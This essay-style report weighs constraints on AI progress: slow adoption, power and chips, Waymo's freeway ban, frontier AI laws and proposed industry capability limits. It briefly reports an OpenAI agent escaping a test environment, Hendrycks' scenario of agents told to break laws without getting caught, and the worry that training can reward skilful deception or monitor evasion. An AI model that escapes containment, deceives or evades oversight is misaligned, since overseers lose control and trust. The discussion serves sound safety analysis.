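Narayanan and Kapoor expect delay mainly because a model can score well on tests without being a useful product. If a model drafts 95 per cent of contracts correctly, a law firm must still check every contract for errors, so it saves much less time than it might expect from the score. Firms also have to change their procedures and retrain staff, which they do most slowly where mistakes can injure people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that nobody can work out a technology's social effects from the technology alone. Few observers, for instance, foresaw how many people would want AI companions.

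This account fits law firms and hospitals well, but it applies much less well to AI research, where the company that trains a model is also its first user and can adopt it the same day. AI companies could therefore use their models to advance research quickly while the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly. The gap might even widen, because a law firm that takes two years to introduce a product would finish with a model several generations old.

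### The electric motor and the chatbot

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described the best-known case of slow diffusion, the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the factories' mechanical power in 1899. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

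The delay came mostly from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners built several cramped storeys around the shaft. Many early adopters just replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the belts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor and engineers could lay out a single-storey factory in the order of the work. But few owners would demolish a sound building to do that, so the new layout spread mainly as old factories wore out.

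People have taken up AI much faster. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. These users didn't have to rebuild anything, because they already owned phones and computers.

Use at work is less intense. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees use AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than before.

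These surveys measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single trend, but together they show a pattern like that of the years when factories had bought electric motors but kept their old belts. Firms may reorganise around AI faster than factories did around electricity, because office procedures are easier to replace than brick buildings and AI, unlike the electric motor, can help with the redesign. A start-up can also organise itself around AI from the beginning and take customers from firms that don't.

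Developers' sales have grown much faster than the survey figures. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed from about 144 per cent to about 47 per cent, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, or under two years' revenue if sales kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter. The company's plans therefore depend on rapid adoption, and a long pause of the kind David described would cause it financial problems long before the pause appeared in national statistics.

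### Power, chips and neighbours

Even willing customers can't use more AI than data centres can run. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected this to more than double by 2030. The world can generate that much electricity, but getting it to particular places on time is difficult. A developer can build a data centre in about two years but may wait longer for a grid connection or a gas turbine.

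Data-centre developers care much more about when they get power than about its price, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the servers for a one-gigawatt data centre cost $30 billion and stay useful for five years. Each year they stand idle wastes about $6 billion, while a year's electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $500 million. The owner would therefore pay double for power that arrived a year sooner. Money can loosen this economic constraint, but only up to the number of turbines and transformers that manufacturers can make.

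Chips are even scarcer. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced AI processors, and a new chip factory usually takes several years to build and bring to full output. Better software would not shorten that wait by much unless AI also sped up construction and the making of precision equipment.

Local communities can also refuse to host data centres. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large one called Project Blue after residents objected to how much water and power it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city, with a cooling system that needed less water. A local refusal can thus delay a project and change its design without reducing the total built nationally, because the developer can try many other towns. Refusals by whole states would have a larger effect.

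### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are an example of a capable AI that needs permission to operate. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In April 2019 Elon Musk forecast more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Brin was about three years too early, a reasonable error for a forecast of when the technology would be demonstrated, but Zimmer's forecast of its adoption was completely wrong.

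By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That distance is long enough for a useful comparison of injury crashes but too short for one of deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about three at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars took several years to cover the 270 million miles, which is less than Americans drive in an hour.

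On 11 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the order. Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and no vehicles collided. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles objected that such incursions kept happening despite earlier corrections. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both commercial service and driverless testing. It will stay in place until Waymo fixes the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

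The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas affected: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It was the second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Rides on city streets continued.

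Restricting Waymo's cars can be reasonable even though they injure so few people. The 82 per cent figure is an average over all Waymo's driving, most of it on city streets, so it can hide a specific fault that is dangerous at freeway speed. The cars also run much the same software. Police can deal with a single human driver who drives into roadworks by mistake, but when a Waymo does so, thousands of others may be liable to make the same mistake. Regulators will therefore tend to restrict a whole fleet at once, and a forecaster should expect such machines to spread in jumps and reversals rather than smoothly.

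A reversal can be final. Cruise, Waymo's main rival, had cars that could drive themselves, but it lost the trust it needed to run them. In October 2023 California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and regulators accused the company of withholding video of the event. Fourteen months later Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

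### Laws for developers, and a proposed limit

Governments have mostly regulated the companies that train the largest models by requiring disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a state law that, from 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California has had a similar law since January 2026, with a 15-day reporting deadline. From 2028 Illinois will also require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

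None of these laws makes developers wait for permission, as American regulators made reactor builders do. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in as revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a year of sales at Anthropic's recent rate, the maximum fine would be around $2 billion. But the EU has also relaxed its timetable, postponing duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

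Industry-wide limits on AI could slow development directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for them in November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, the text-prediction score that Pachocki had just published.

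Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did offer some evidence that it would accept delays to its own work. It says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September because an agent had escaped from a test environment. But one company's short pause after an accident is weak evidence that several rivals would stop before an accident happened.

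Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that he was eager to work on shared measures but that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he cited OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than the company's o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's index of overall ability (137 against 149). A limit based on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. o3's higher score came largely from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage that perplexity measures.

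Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by adjusting training to make the score look worse without making the model less capable. And if only the first stage of training had a limit, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Anthropic also worries that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

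Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are harder to game together than perplexity alone, but most of them depend on tests that the developer runs on its own unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that might help. Its principles, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Unlike a regulator who saw only the published score, these evaluators could notice a company deliberately worsening it.

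## How competition selects which technologies get built

Without an agreed limit, an AI laboratory that slowed down alone might lose its customers to one that didn't. Competition put similar pressure on makers of earlier technologies. American companies made about 4,200 cars in 1900. Roughly 40 per cent ran on steam, 38 per cent on electricity and 22 per cent on petrol. Drivers and investors compared the cars, manufacturers copied the ones that sold, and by the mid-1920s nearly every new car ran on petrol.

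Competition between technologies resembles natural selection. Variants appear, some attract money and imitators, and the rest disappear. But people can look ahead. An engineer can borrow an idea from a rival product, and a government can support a losing design because it expects the design to improve. The outcome therefore depends partly on how long someone will fund a technology that doesn't yet cover its costs.

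### Products along the way

Suppose a machine worth $100 billion is six stages of development away. Each stage takes four years and has an 80 per cent chance of success. All six succeed about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶), and the reward arrives after 24 years. To an investor who wants a return of 10 per cent a year, this prospect is worth

$100 billion × 0.26 / 1.1²⁴ ≈ $2.7 billion

today. If the work costs more than that, the investor won't start, however good the finished machine would be. A government content with 3 per cent a year could justify spending about $13 billion. Nobody needs so much patience if each stage produces something people will buy. Chipmakers had paying customers at every stage, whereas builders of molecular assemblers had nothing to sell.

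The intermediate products may belong to a different industry. Early electric cars lost partly because their batteries were heavy and held little energy, and for decades few people would pay to develop better batteries for cars. In 1991 Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for portable devices such as camcorders. Phone and laptop makers then bought them in growing numbers, and prices fell. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on 6,831 small cells of a type used in laptops. A forecaster who studied only the car market would have missed this source of better batteries.

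Drexler's First Law, as given in Edge's *Drexler's Law*, is that technology moves towards the limits of physics. This is plausible for any quality that buyers will pay to improve at each step, such as chip density, but it does not hold for every quality. Airliners today cruise at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Physics allows faster airliners, since Concorde flew more than twice as fast, but airlines preferred cheaper seats, so manufacturers improved fuel economy instead of speed. A forecaster who uses Drexler's law must first work out which qualities customers will now pay to improve.

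### Early leads and lock-in

Petrol cars may have owed part of their success to luck. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) suggests that petrol took a decisive lead in America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Manufacturers then made petrol cars in quantity and kept improving them. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a modern steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. His dates look too early, since petrol cars were still the smallest group in 1900, but the mechanism could have worked a few years later.

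The mechanism is increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, published the best-known version of his model in 1989. The table gives some figures from his example.

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Value of technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

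Technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and technology B is worth 4, so the first buyer chooses A. This makes A slightly better for the second buyer, who also chooses it, as does everyone after that. Once 100 people have adopted A, it is worth 20 to each of them, though B would have been worth 34 to each if they had all chosen it. Nobody switches, because B is still worth only 4 to the first person who tries it. A subsidy of 7 for B would have changed the first buyer's choice, but getting someone to choose B now would take a subsidy of more than 16.

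In Arthur's fuller model, buyers differ. Half naturally prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each buyer values their favourite at $9 more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds $2 to a technology's value. Once one technology is five adopters ahead, its lead is worth $10, so even buyers who prefer the other choose it, and the market is locked in. Until then, each purchase moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, and it takes 25 buyers on average for one technology to get five ahead. Someone who knew everything about both technologies could predict that one of them would take the whole market, but not which one.

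Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reprint the figures in the table and object that real buyers and sellers would not be so passive. A company that owns B, perhaps through a patent, can offer discounts to early buyers. If the values rise evenly between the columns, discounts totaling only about 63 for the first 20 buyers would be enough for B to attract later buyers without help. A hundred adopters would then each be better off by 14 than with A, or 1,400 in total, and the company could charge for part of that gain. The owner of A could offer discounts too, but would have less future value to fund them. Buyers can also look ahead, and anyone who expects a hundred others to follow will choose B without a discount.

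The economists Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the standard examples. They found that August Dvorak, then a naval officer, had himself supervised the US Navy study often cited as proof that his keyboard layout is much faster than QWERTY, and that other studies found little or no advantage. Sony's Betamax video recorder had a two-year head start but still lost to VHS, whose tapes ran longer. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* cites both QWERTY and VHS as cases in which the market settled on an inferior technology, but the evidence for either is poor.

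These objections work well for consumer products when both technologies exist and somebody owns the better one. They are weaker when nobody has built enough of B to know the figures in its row. For example, the US Navy chose water-cooled reactors for its submarines because they were compact, and the builders of the first American nuclear power stations drew on the Navy's experience. Most of the world's power reactors now use ordinary water. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan argued that this early lead had shut out designs that might have been better. Nobody can test that claim properly, because the alternatives weren't built in comparable numbers. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that less is known about lock-in outside markets.

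People can also break out of a lock-in by political means. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, argue that this requires a third source of selection besides the market and the technology itself, such as government policy. In Sweden, for example, no driver could safely move from the left side of the road to the right alone, and 83 per cent of voters rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. Parliament later ordered it anyway, and the whole country switched on 3 September 1967.

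### Rivalry between states

Competition can also push people into adopting a technology they would all rather do without. For example, two countries may each be deciding whether to build an expensive weapon. Building it costs 2. A country that builds it alone gains an advantage worth 5, and its rival loses 5. If both build it, the advantages cancel out. The table shows the result for one country.

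| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Does not build | 0 | −5 |
| Builds | 3 | −2 |

Each country is better off by 3 if it builds, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and end up at −2, although both would have preferred to stay at 0.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a limited form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society. Many historians and sociologists reject that view because, when they study a particular machine closely, they find people arguing about it and making choices. Dafoe accepts that people make choices, but he argues that military and economic competition limits which choices last. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Those that grow richer or stronger conquer the others, take their markets or set an example that the others copy.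 Arrangements that weaken a society become rare, even if its members liked them. Dafoe called this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism".

Dafoe's argument depends most on scale. Competition may leave few options over centuries and across many countries, but a single town choosing a tram system this decade has many. Competitive pressure should also be weaker where rivals are far away. Japan's rulers kept tight control of guns for more than two centuries while the country was united and faced little threat from abroad. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan acquired a modern army and navy within a few decades.

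Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, studied the spread of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more states. They argue that established industries usually lobby against new technology, and that leaders overrule these industries when they fear falling behind other countries. The study has more than 90,000 observations, but the balance of world power changes slowly, so these cover only a few distinct periods. Much else changed between those periods, so the evidence that rivalry caused the faster adoption is weaker than the number of observations suggests.

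The Apollo Moon programme shows how much a government will spend to beat a rival. In April 1961, eight days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit, President Kennedy asked his vice-president whether there was any space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". A Moon landing suited this purpose because both countries would have to develop a much larger rocket, so the Soviet lead would matter less. NASA's share of federal spending rose from about 1 per cent in 1961 to 4.4 per cent in 1966. No private customer would have paid close to that much for a trip to the Moon.

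NASA's budget began to fall three years before the first Moon landing, partly because engineers had finished most of the development and partly because the Vietnam War was expensive. Winning the race to the Moon then removed the main reason to continue, though it explains only part of the decline. In 1970 NASA cancelled three planned landings, and by 1975 its share of federal spending was back to about 1 per cent.

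Rivalry also affected what the engineers built. In the 1950s the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun proposed starting with reusable ships and a space station. Apollo skipped those steps to save time and discarded almost the whole rocket on every flight. When the funding ended, the program left no cheap transport for anyone else to use.

### Competition and AI

In a 1993 paper for NASA, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave three reasons to expect machines that surpass people. Fisher and Severini note that one of them, competition, was new to his argument. Vinge thought the gains from superintelligent machines would be so great that people would do anything to be first, and that laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them.

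The best criticism is that this race depends on what the competitors believe. Fisher and Severini argue that confidence in AI's transformative power itself creates the pressure to move first. In the weapon example, if both governments thought a lead was worth only 1, neither would build, because building costs 2. Vinge's argument also requires the winner to benefit. If building the machine adds an expected loss of more than 3, because the builder may lose control of it, each country does better by not building, whatever its rival does. Leaders who underestimate that danger might still race, but persuading them of it would give them a reason to stop.

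In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety asks what kind of AI would result from competition. He argues that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection because they will vary, later versions will keep features of earlier ones, and some will spread more than others. In his main example, some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while less scrupulous companies tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options and so tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. As months pass without an obvious mistake, managers check the agents' work less often to save money.

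Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread at people's expense, whether or not anyone designed them to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the term even to an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems, because people then have less control over what they have built.

The strength of this selection depends on how often customers or regulators catch dishonest agents. Suppose that agents willing to break the law win 5 per cent more business in each generation than honest ones. If they start as one agent in a hundred, they will be half of all agents after about 94 generations. Hendrycks thinks several generations could eventually pass within minutes. But if customers or regulators catch and withdraw more than about 4.8 per cent of the dishonest agents in each generation, their share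 shrinks instead.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make the main objection by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals. Wild animals evolved to look after themselves, but breeders chose dogs and cattle partly for docility. Companies and customers likewise choose which AIs to copy, and they can choose obedient ones even in a fiercely competitive market. Boudry repeated the case in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where he also addresses the separate argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. He thinks that argument rests on disputed assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

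Domestication is the better description of AI today, because people still decide which models to train and sell. But domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Developers, like breeders, can select only for what they notice, so rewarding apparent honesty may also reward skilful deception. An obedient AI might also cheat other people on its owner's behalf, just as a well-trained guard dog can be dangerous to everyone except its owner. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become dangerous in the way he describes if they copied themselves and competed without human control.

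### Technologies that people held back

If Vinge is right, nobody can hold back a sufficiently useful technology for long. The research group AI Impacts has looked for counterexamples in its *Resisted technological temptations project*, which collects cases where people had a large, concrete incentive to pursue a technology but were put off by ethical concerns or risks to others.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three cases of restraint. One is geoengineering by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth, which might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Scientists and campaigners opposed even small experiments, and governments could then cite the lack of research as a reason not to go ahead. This restraint has weakened since the atmospheric chemist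 Paul Crutzen published an influential article in 2006, after which the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

Another case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa suggests that regulators and ethics boards are cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something useful. The third case is nuclear power. Korzekwa points out that building fewer plants also gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

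Korzekwa acknowledges that all three cases have the same weakness. Society might have gained trillions of dollars, but it is unclear how much any one company or government could have kept. A vaccine maker, for instance, might have earned little extra by starting sales a month earlier. The cases show that people can forgo a large public benefit, which is easier than forgoing a large private one.

Weapons are a harder test, because a government that builds one expects to keep the advantage. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists biological weapons and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that the group had not investigated. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them came into force in 1975. American officials had concluded that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent and that germ weapons might mainly help poorer countries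 threaten richer ones. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia did not admit the cause until 1992.

The American half of this history counts against Vinge's view. The United States kept to its decision for decades even though its main rival cheated, and it suffered no visible military loss. Rivalry forces a country to adopt a technology only if the country would be at a serious disadvantage without it.

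Human germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By the end of 2025 no one else had announced such a birth. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, which is safer, so few have a strong reason to want editing. Demand could grow if editing became safe enough to use for improving healthy embryos. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million for research on the technique.

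Restraint lasted longest where people had an acceptable substitute, such as nuclear deterrence instead of biological weapons, or embryo screening instead of embryo editing. It failed when somebody expected to gain and could work in secret, as the Soviet government did, or in a small laboratory, as He Jiankui did.

AI is a difficult case by these standards. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, so they have more to lose by holding back. Inspectors can also recognise a reactor easily, but they might struggle to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine. Restraint would be easier to enforce if powerful AI continued to need large, traceable facilities. But it might also have to be much stricter, because a single AI system built in violation could endanger the whole world.

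## How to weigh the constraints in an AI scenario

AI partly resembles several earlier cases but does not repeat any of them. The table shows which stage each technology has reached: physical possibility, demonstration, affordability, permission or common use.

| Case | Highest rung reached | What decided the outcome | Who paid, or would have paid | Did the steps on the way earn money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
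| Space colonies | Allowed by physics | Economic: launch costs, and cheaper electricity on Earth | Governments | No |
| Fusion power | Allowed by physics; no plant has produced net electricity | Undecided; so far, hard engineering and thin funding | Governments, later investors too | Very little |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Allowed by physics, though some scientists dispute it | Hard science, and an evolutionary constraint: nothing to sell along the way | Nobody on the necessary scale | No |
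| Solar power | Common use | Economic: subsidies carried panels until they were cheap | German electricity customers, then buyers everywhere | Yes, with subsidies at first |
| Computer chips | Common use | Economic: each generation paid for the next | The American military, then computer makers | Yes |
| Nuclear fission | Common use, at about a tenth of the world capacity forecast for 2000 | Economic and institutional: weak demand, rising building costs, new safety rules | Electricity companies and their customers | Yes, once a plant opened |
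| Supersonic airliners | Demonstrated, with a small subsidised service | Economic: cost per seat | The British and French governments | No |
| AI | Common use for chatbots; nobody has demonstrated a takeoff | Undecided | Investors, subscribers and businesses | Yes, though not always a profit |

AI has most in common with chips. Customers pay for every version, so a developer has income before the final machine exists, and engineers can change a model and test it within days. AI data centres are more like nuclear power stations, because they take years to build, need the neighbours' consent, and require companies to commit money on a forecast of demand, as American electricity companies did for reactors they later cancelled. An accident at one AI developer could also bring new rules for all of them.

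Seven historical cases are too few to give odds, and these were chosen because they are famous or instructive. We can't infer anything about AI's chances from the two that succeeded completely. The third column is also a matter of judgement. J. Storrs Hall, for example, would put regulation first for fission. Larger samples of forecasts exist, with hit rates from 14 to 76 per cent, but the people who scored them did not sort the failures by constraint.

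### Precedents for a pathway

Climate researchers have the most developed method for this kind of problem. Their computer models produce over a thousand pathways for the world's energy system, many of which would limit global warming to 1.5°C. The pathways are consistent with physics and the models' economic assumptions, but people might not follow them. Jewell and Cherp (2020), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, proposed three questions to ask about any pathway: what has to be feasible, when and where, and for whom?

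Three years later, Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, defined feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions". In their example, Anna might cross a lake. The crossing is plausible if she could do it by getting a boat and learning to sail, feasible if she has a boat and is already learning, and probable only if she can sail and also needs something on the other side. Many AI scenarios establish that an outcome is plausible, then give a date as if they had established that it is probable.

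The method combines two ways of forecasting that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished. In the inside view, a forecaster studies the plan and its obstacles. In the outside view, the forecaster ignores those details and looks at how similar projects turned out. Kahneman learned the difference while writing a school textbook with colleagues in the 1970s. The team expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish the book.

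Jewell and Cherp build what they call a feasibility space in five steps. The forecaster defines the change the pathway requires, finds similar past changes, measures their speed on a common scale, plots them against the conditions that made them easier or harder, and then puts the pathway on the same chart. The forecaster then returns to the inside view, because the new case may have features that none of the old ones had.

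Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, searched the records of 105 countries from 1960 to 2018 for rapid declines in the use of fossil fuels to generate electricity. They found 43 cases in which a large electricity system cut its use of a fuel by at least 5 per cent of total supply within ten years. They plotted the speed of each decline against the growth in electricity demand, since a fuel is harder to give up when demand is rising. They then divided the chart into zones with many cases, few cases and no cases, plus a fourth zone for declines caused by the collapse of the Soviet economy.

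About half of the 1.5°C pathways required coal in Asia to decline faster than any fuel did in the 43 cases. Among the pathways that stay closest to 1.5°C throughout the century, the median pathway cut coal by 31 per cent of Asia's electricity supply between 2020 and 2030. The best precedent of similar size was the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which cut coal by 11 per cent of supply between 2008 and 2018. Demand in the OECD grew by only 1 per cent, whereas Asian demand grew by 27 per cent in the pathways. The OECD's coal plants were also much older, averaging 31 years at the start compared with 12 in Asia.

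A lack of precedent doesn't make something impossible. Britain cut coal by 30 per cent of its supply between 2007 and 2017, faster than almost any large system before it, so a forecaster in 2006 who treated the historical record as a limit would have been wrong. Vinichenko and colleagues concede that "the future is always different from the past". But stronger policies and cheaper technology aren't enough reason to expect faster change. As Jewell and Cherp point out, those forces operated in the past too, along with vested interests and local opposition, and the historical speeds are the net result. Anyone who expects record speed should explain why the balance will be different this time.

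AI forecasters argue that machines would supply the labour that used to limit growth. This is a serious argument, but it applies to only some stages of a scenario. For example, robots might build a factory faster without shortening the wait for a planning committee to meet.

Forecasters can also use past growth to estimate probabilities. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues simulated 13,000 worlds to learn how growth in the first few countries relates to global growth. Using only data up to 2015, their central estimate of solar panels' share of the world's electricity in 2023 was 4.8 per cent, and the actual share was 5.3 per cent. Extending exponential growth gave 12 per cent, and fitting a standard S-shaped curve gave 1.5 per cent. By this method, the pledge that governments made in 2023 to triple renewable capacity by 2030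 is near the 95th percentile of projected growth, so the odds of meeting it are only about one in twenty.

The researchers warn that their model cannot capture sudden breaks with the past, and an AI takeoff would be one. The method is therefore most useful for the physical parts of an AI scenario, such as power stations, factories and fleets of robots, which have long histories to compare with. It is much less useful for predicting how fast AI models will improve.

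### Scoring each kind of constraint

A different method scores each pathway on each kind of constraint. IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, describes a framework with five kinds: geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. A change is of low concern if the literature documents something similar, medium if one could plausibly extrapolate it from current knowledge, and high if its speed would be unprecedented and speculative. For instance, the concern is medium if wind power's share of electricity supply grows by more than 10 percentage points in a decade, and high if it grows by more than 20. The thresholds for nuclear power are half as large because big plants are harder to build in large numbers.

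When researchers applied this framework to the 1.5°C pathways, they were most concerned about institutions. Many pathways required rapid emissions cuts in regions whose governments probably could not carry them out. The energy models had mostly omitted this constraint, as AI scenarios often do.

Combining the scores makes them less useful, because the worst score is a better guide than the average for anything essential. Suppose low, medium and high concern count as 1, 2 and 3, and a scenario scores 1 on four constraints and 3 on the fifth. The framework combines scores with a geometric mean, which here is the fifth root of 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 3, or about 1.25. That is close to low concern, but the project would stop if the fifth constraint were a licence that the authorities refused.

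Jewell and Cherp raise two other problems. Experts draw on different literatures to score different technologies, so the scores may not be comparable. One assessment found that public acceptance was a barrier for electric cars but not for solar power, which is hard to justify without a study that measured acceptance of both in the same way. A long list of barriers can also make a forecaster more confident in a scenario, because detail makes a story feel realistic.

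Climate modellers now vet their scenarios with simpler rules. Under the *Feasibility Concern* criteria of IAMC, their international consortium, a scenario gets a flag if its next five years depart substantially from announced projects and market forecasts, or if its growth rates from 2035 onwards are out of line with general expectations. A flag does not mean that the scenario is impossible. AI scenarios could go through the same check. For example, if a scenario needs 50 gigawatts of new data centres within two years, companies should already have ordered the turbines to power them.

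### Ten factors and a product

Instead of comparing a scenario with the past, forecasters can break it into steps and multiply the probabilities. The judges of Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI gave between about 10 and 45 per cent odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) replied in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions. They set a high bar, requiring AI to be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. The $25 figure was their more precise version of the contest's definition, which required AI to do nearly all tasks at roughly human cost.

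| Condition | Their probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | AI speeds up AI research but cannot yet do all the important parts alone |
| AI learns new work faster than people do | 40% | Largely met where a computer can mark the answers, as in code and mathematics |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Plausible for much office work; unproven for everything a person does |
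| People invent cheap, capable robots and make them at scale | 60% | Factories make fewer than 20,000 humanoid robots a year |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | Companies are spending heavily; one firm makes most of the best chips |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | American and European laws have not stopped development |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | OpenAI paused some work briefly after an agent escaped |
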